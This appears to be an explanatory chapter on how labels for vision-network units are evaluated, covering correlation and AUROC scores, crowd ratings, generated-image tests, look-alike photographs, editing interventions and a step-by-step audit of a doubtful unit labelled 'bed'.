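In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 published evaluations of labels, though they look very different, all amount to comparing two lists of numbers, one with the unit's activation on each image and one with how well the label fits each image. The evaluations differ in the images they use, whether they score whole images or smaller pieces, who or what judges the fit, and the formula that compares the lists. The team tested 18 formulas, holding everything else constant.

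The first set of tests halves or doubles a correct concept's positive labels to imitate labels that are too narrow or too broad. The team also tried real broader categories instead of random extra labels and got essentially the same results.

A second test used units whose function is known, such as a classifier's output units. The team scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings outranked the wrong ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing scores about 0.

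| Score | Drops when the label is too narrow | Drops when the label is too broad | Ranks correct labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% of units | 100% | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
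| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half the sample from top images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Correlation did best overall. Cosine similarity came close, but it is riskier because adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes its value. IoU did slightly worse, probably because it discards information by reducing each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire". Passing the tests is necessary, but a score that passes can still mislead if the images are bad.

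Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit, so their "recall" is the precision in the bus example and their "precision" is the recall. AUROC can also be calculated in either direction. The version in the table measures whether the unit responds more strongly to images with the concept than to images without it, and it lets through labels that are too narrow. The other version measures whether the concept is more often present in images that activate the unit, and it lets through labels that are too broad. The AUROC figures of 95% and 59% are for this second version.

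Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit responds equally to all 50 buses in a collection of 1,000 photographs and to nothing else. "Bus" then has an AUROC of 1. If half the bus labels are removed, 25 buses become negatives, but they make up so few of the 975 negatives that the AUROC drops only to 0.987, while the IoU drops to 0.5. With a concept in 1 image out of 1,000, the drop in AUROC would be too small for the test to count. Accuracy also works poorly for rare concepts. In the bus example, it gives the false label "bed" a score of 0.90.

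### Human ratings beyond the top images

In the usual human evaluation, people look at a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, which never dropped when a label was too broad. Raters would also approve a corrupted label. If altered photographs of beds fill unit 191's top 15 images, the raters will see 15 beds and accept the label "bed".

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge images from across the unit's range of activations. Each worker saw a label and 15 images and marked the ones that showed the concept. The team then estimated the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

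Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per label, and a small random sample might contain no buses. The team used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict how well the label fits each image. They then sampled more heavily from images where the prediction and the activation were both far from average, and gave those images less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling.

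The workers' mistakes were a bigger problem than one might expect. They gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If one such worker rated the 1,000 photographs in the bus example, they would correctly mark about 43 of the 50 buses but also mark about 124 photographs without a bus, so most of the marks would be wrong. Taking the majority of several ratings helps, but the team found that Bayes' rule works better. If a bus appears in 1% of images and two workers independently report one, the odds are

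$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 0.45$$

which is a probability of 31%. If SigLIP had already put the chance of a bus at 50%, the same two reports would raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's guess as the starting point cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five or so.

The final design used two workers and 90 images for each label, and cost 72 cents per label. At that price, testing one label for each of the 512 units in unit 191's layer would cost about $370. In trials with real workers, the estimated correlation differed from the true one by about 12% on average when SigLIP's guess was the starting point, and by 16% without it.

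The team compared five labelling methods on 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng developed to fit a unit's whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, 0.19, even when restricted to one concept per unit. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.16. MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect and INVERT, a method that picks the concept with the highest AUROC, each scored about 0.12. Linear Explanations chose its labels with SigLIP, which the team also used in the rating step. It still came first when the team left SigLIP out of that step, but its lead over the runner-up on each network was only slightly larger than the combined standard error of the two scores.

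Describe-and-Dissect came last here on average, although raters had strongly preferred its labels in the study by Bai and colleagues. This may be because those raters saw only the top images for each unit. A detailed description of these images appeals to people who see only them, but it can be too specific to predict the unit's weaker responses.

This design would show an auditor that the label "bed" is wrong when tested on fresh photographs. An auditor worried about attacks on SigLIP could leave SigLIP's guess out of the rating step, but would then need more ratings.

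### Generated pictures

An auditor who can't find enough photographs can generate them. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a standard test with three steps:

1. Give the label to an image generator and have it draw 50 pictures. The prompt asks for a realistic close-up photograph of the concept.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average the unit's activation map for each one.
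3. Calculate the AUROC of the generated pictures against the control photographs. A second score divides the difference in average activation by the spread among the controls.

The team tried this test on 50 output units in each of four networks, where the class name is the correct label. Correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The test therefore separates correct labels from completely wrong ones very well. It is less clear how the test scores a partly correct label, especially for a unit inside the network.

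Kopf and colleagues then compared labelling methods on units in the second-to-last layer. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by AUROC. CLIP-Dissect's word list included the class names, and its score was only 0.87 when Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the test without them. MILAN's low score is partly due to the limits of image generation, because it produces phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and no generator can draw "similar patterns" in a way that tests the label. Scores were lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to things that are hard to put into words.

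The test should show that the label on unit 191 is false, because generated pictures of ordinary beds shouldn't activate the unit. Altered photographs in the control set wouldn't make the label pass. Each control photograph counts equally toward the AUROC, so if 4% of them are corrupt, they can change it by at most 0.04.

A label that is too narrow is much harder to catch. For a unit that responds to all buses, pictures of red buses will activate it strongly, and "red bus" will score almost as well as "bus". Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the control set. It contains buses too, but the test counts them as negatives, so it has to use a score that ignores them. They suggest measuring recall on generated pictures and precision on real photographs that a person or a model has checked. The F1 score then combines the two:

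$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "red bus", with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, F1 is 0.33. For "bus" it is 0.80.

The network may also process generated pictures differently from photographs. Kopf and colleagues compared the two for the same output units and found that generated pictures activated the units slightly more strongly, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. This suggests that the difference is small for output units in untampered networks. A developer could still build a network to treat generated pictures differently, much as Geirhos and colleagues did with feature visualizations. The label "bed" could then score well on CoSy but fail a count on real photographs.

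### Labels chosen by the test they have to pass

LINE runs the same kind of test as part of labelling and returns the candidate label that scores highest on generated images. It also records the other candidates' scores. For the unit that LINE labelled "weightlifting", that concept scored 1.46, "pool table" 0.88 and "dumbbell" 0.72. An auditor could add "bed" and "bus" to unit 191's list of candidates and compare their scores.

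CoSy may favour LINE because the test resembles the process LINE uses to find its labels. Across six combinations of network and training data, LINE's labels had an average AUROC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for the best older method. LINE and CoSy also used the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUROC fell to 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a small part of the lead.

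The team also measured the correlation between each unit's activations and SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits each validation photograph. LINE's average was 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Taking the best concept from LINE's starting list, without the loop, gave 0.045, although the loop raised the AUROC on generated pictures from 0.90 to 0.95. On the two vision transformers, the starting concepts had slightly higher correlations than the final labels. Much of the loop's gain on generated pictures therefore doesn't carry over to the unit's behaviour on photographs.

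Correlations of this kind can rank labels within one study, but there is no fixed threshold for a good label, so 0.047 doesn't prove that the labels are nearly worthless. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's average correlation was 0.03 in this study and 0.19 in the automatic comparison that Oikarinen and colleagues ran before their crowd study. Both used SigLIP, and the gap probably comes mainly from how they converted its output into a score.

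### Photographs that look alike

Ordinary photographs can also provide a controlled comparison. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani and colleagues use CLIP to pair each of a unit's top images with the most similar photograph among those that activate the unit less than average. Whatever appears in both is unlikely to be what the unit detects. They used this method to separate the spider web from the spider.

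A vision-language model also generated more specific labels when given both the top images and the look-alikes. It proposed three labels for each of 200 sparse autoencoder features, and 390 of these labels were different when it was given only the top images, compared with 529 when it was also given the look-alikes. One feature's top images showed women in many settings, while its look-alikes mostly showed men. Adding the look-alikes changed the feature's labels from human activities to women. An auditor searching the original labels for units that respond to gender would have missed this feature.

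An auditor could also use look-alikes to detect altered photographs, though *Contrastive Semantic Projection* doesn't test this. Suppose the developer's top images for unit 191 all show beds. The auditor searches a new collection for the photographs most similar to these. If those also show beds but barely activate the unit, "bed" can't be the explanation, and something invisible must distinguish the developer's images. The collection should be new because an attacker may have altered every photograph of a bed in the original one, leaving only rooms without beds as look-alikes.

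The automatic version of the method can go wrong. It represents each image as a list of numbers from CLIP and subtracts the part that a top image shares with its look-alike:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle \, \phi(x^-)$$

Here *φ* is CLIP's representation, scaled to length 1, *x*⁺ is the top image, *x*⁻ is its look-alike, and *γ* controls how much to subtract. For a feature that responded to elephants, the look-alikes showed other animals in the same habitat. With *γ* = 1, the subtraction removed too much of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the method returned "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

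The problem grows as the pairs become more alike. In the skin-cancer model, the two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a remainder 0.28 times as long as the original, so small errors in CLIP's representation matter much more. An auditor can avoid this by checking the pairs by eye.

### Removing the object or changing the feature

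A more direct test removes the named object from a photograph and checks whether the activation falls. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for some of LINE's labels, using an image-editing model. Removing the volcano from photographs that had strongly activated a "volcano" unit reduced the activation almost to zero, and removing the steam train had the same effect on a "steam train" unit.

For other units, the editor left the object in place or changed something unrelated. Edited images sometimes had a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. A drop in activation is therefore weak evidence until the auditor has ruled out side effects of the editing. As a simple control, the auditor can have the editor remove something else, such as a tree beside the bus, and check that the activation stays high.

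The reverse approach changes the unit and looks at what happens to the picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this for sparse autoencoder features in two recent vision transformers. Each feature corresponds to a direction *w* in the representation of an image patch. If *h* is the representation and *z* the feature's activation there, the researchers replace *h* with

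$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

A *γ* of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. A separate decoder then turns the altered representation back into an image. One feature's top images could be explained by pale tail feathers, tail pose or birds in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter without changing the pose, which confirmed pale tail feathers as the label.

To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues ran a test that can be used for labels in general. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, received an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and had to predict which photograph activated the feature more. The two photographs activated the feature very differently, although the network represented them similarly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

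| What the evaluator received | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A text label | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Top images | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| Top images and weakly activating images | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| Both, plus pictures of the changed feature | 69–75% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover two networks, with three datasets of birds or cars. Text, shown in the first row, was only slightly better than guessing when the photographs showed similar birds or cars. The researchers chose difficult pairs on purpose, so a "bus" label might still separate buses from beds, but the figures do show how much a short phrase leaves out. Pictures of the changed feature improved the prediction in seven of eight cases, but by less than two percentage points, and weakly activating photographs helped more.

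A single reconstructed picture is also poor evidence about a single patch feature. When the researchers checked whether a patch feature's activation moved in the direction they intended, it did so only 64% of the time. The figure was 87% for features of the network's summary of the whole image, which they changed through combinations of patch features.

In principle, reconstructions could help against altered probing images, because changing the photographs doesn't change the feature's direction. But if the developer altered the network, a decoder trained on the original network may show what the direction represented before the change. The auditor also needs a decoder that matches the network, and few networks have one.

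### An audit of one doubtful unit

Suppose an auditor receives a network, a set of probing images and a list of labels, and doubts the label "bed" for unit 191. The checks that take the least work come first. The numbers below are invented, except those from the 1,000-photograph example.

1. Write down what would count as success before looking at any results. The auditor decides that the unit must reach a precision and recall of at least 0.5 for beds on fresh photographs, counting the top 5% as firing. If the label were "similar patterns", the audit would end here, because no photograph could count against it.

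2. Run the labelling method on 100 resamples of the developer's images. If "bed" came out in only 30 runs, with other labels sharing the rest, the auditor would reject it as unstable. It comes out in 97. Altered images stay in the resamples, so this result doesn't clear the label.

3. Compare a sample of the images with independent originals. Differences too large for recompression to explain would end the developer's case for the label, and the auditor would start again from the originals. In this audit the developer took the photographs privately, so no originals exist.

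4. Collect 2,000 fresh photographs and split them in half. Run the labelling method on the first half to find a rival label, which turns out to be "bus". Then count the unit's firings on the second half. The result is the table at the start: 0.04 for "bed" and 0.80 for "bus". This ends the audit of "bed", which is false for this network on ordinary photographs. The auditor also has a reason to suspect the developer's images, since the same method gives "bed" on those and "bus" on fresh ones. If "bed" had scored 0.80, the auditor would have kept it and put it through the remaining steps instead.

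5. Test whether "bus" names something incidental. The auditor finds 50 photographs of empty roads and bus stops, and 50 of buses in garages or on grass. If the unit fired on 35 of the empty roads and only 4 of the buses, "bus" would fail too, and "road" would be the next label to test. It fires on 3 of the empty roads and 38 of the buses.

6. Generate 50 pictures of buses and compare the unit's responses with those to 50 photographs of similar buses. If the unit fired on 40 photographs but only 5 generated pictures, the auditor would try a second generator. If the gap remained, the auditor would stop using generated pictures for this network and look for parts of it that treat them differently. Here the unit fires on 42 generated pictures, so they can fill gaps in the photographs, such as buses in snow.

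7. Have two people mark buses in photographs from the whole range of activations, including those that activate the unit only moderately. If most of the moderate responses were to dogs, the auditor would reject "bus" as a complete description and record both subjects. If the moderate responses are mostly to lorries and trams, the auditor can compare "bus" with "large vehicle" by IoU on another fresh set. The audit ends when one label clearly wins, or when the two score so similarly that the photographs can't separate them and the auditor records both.
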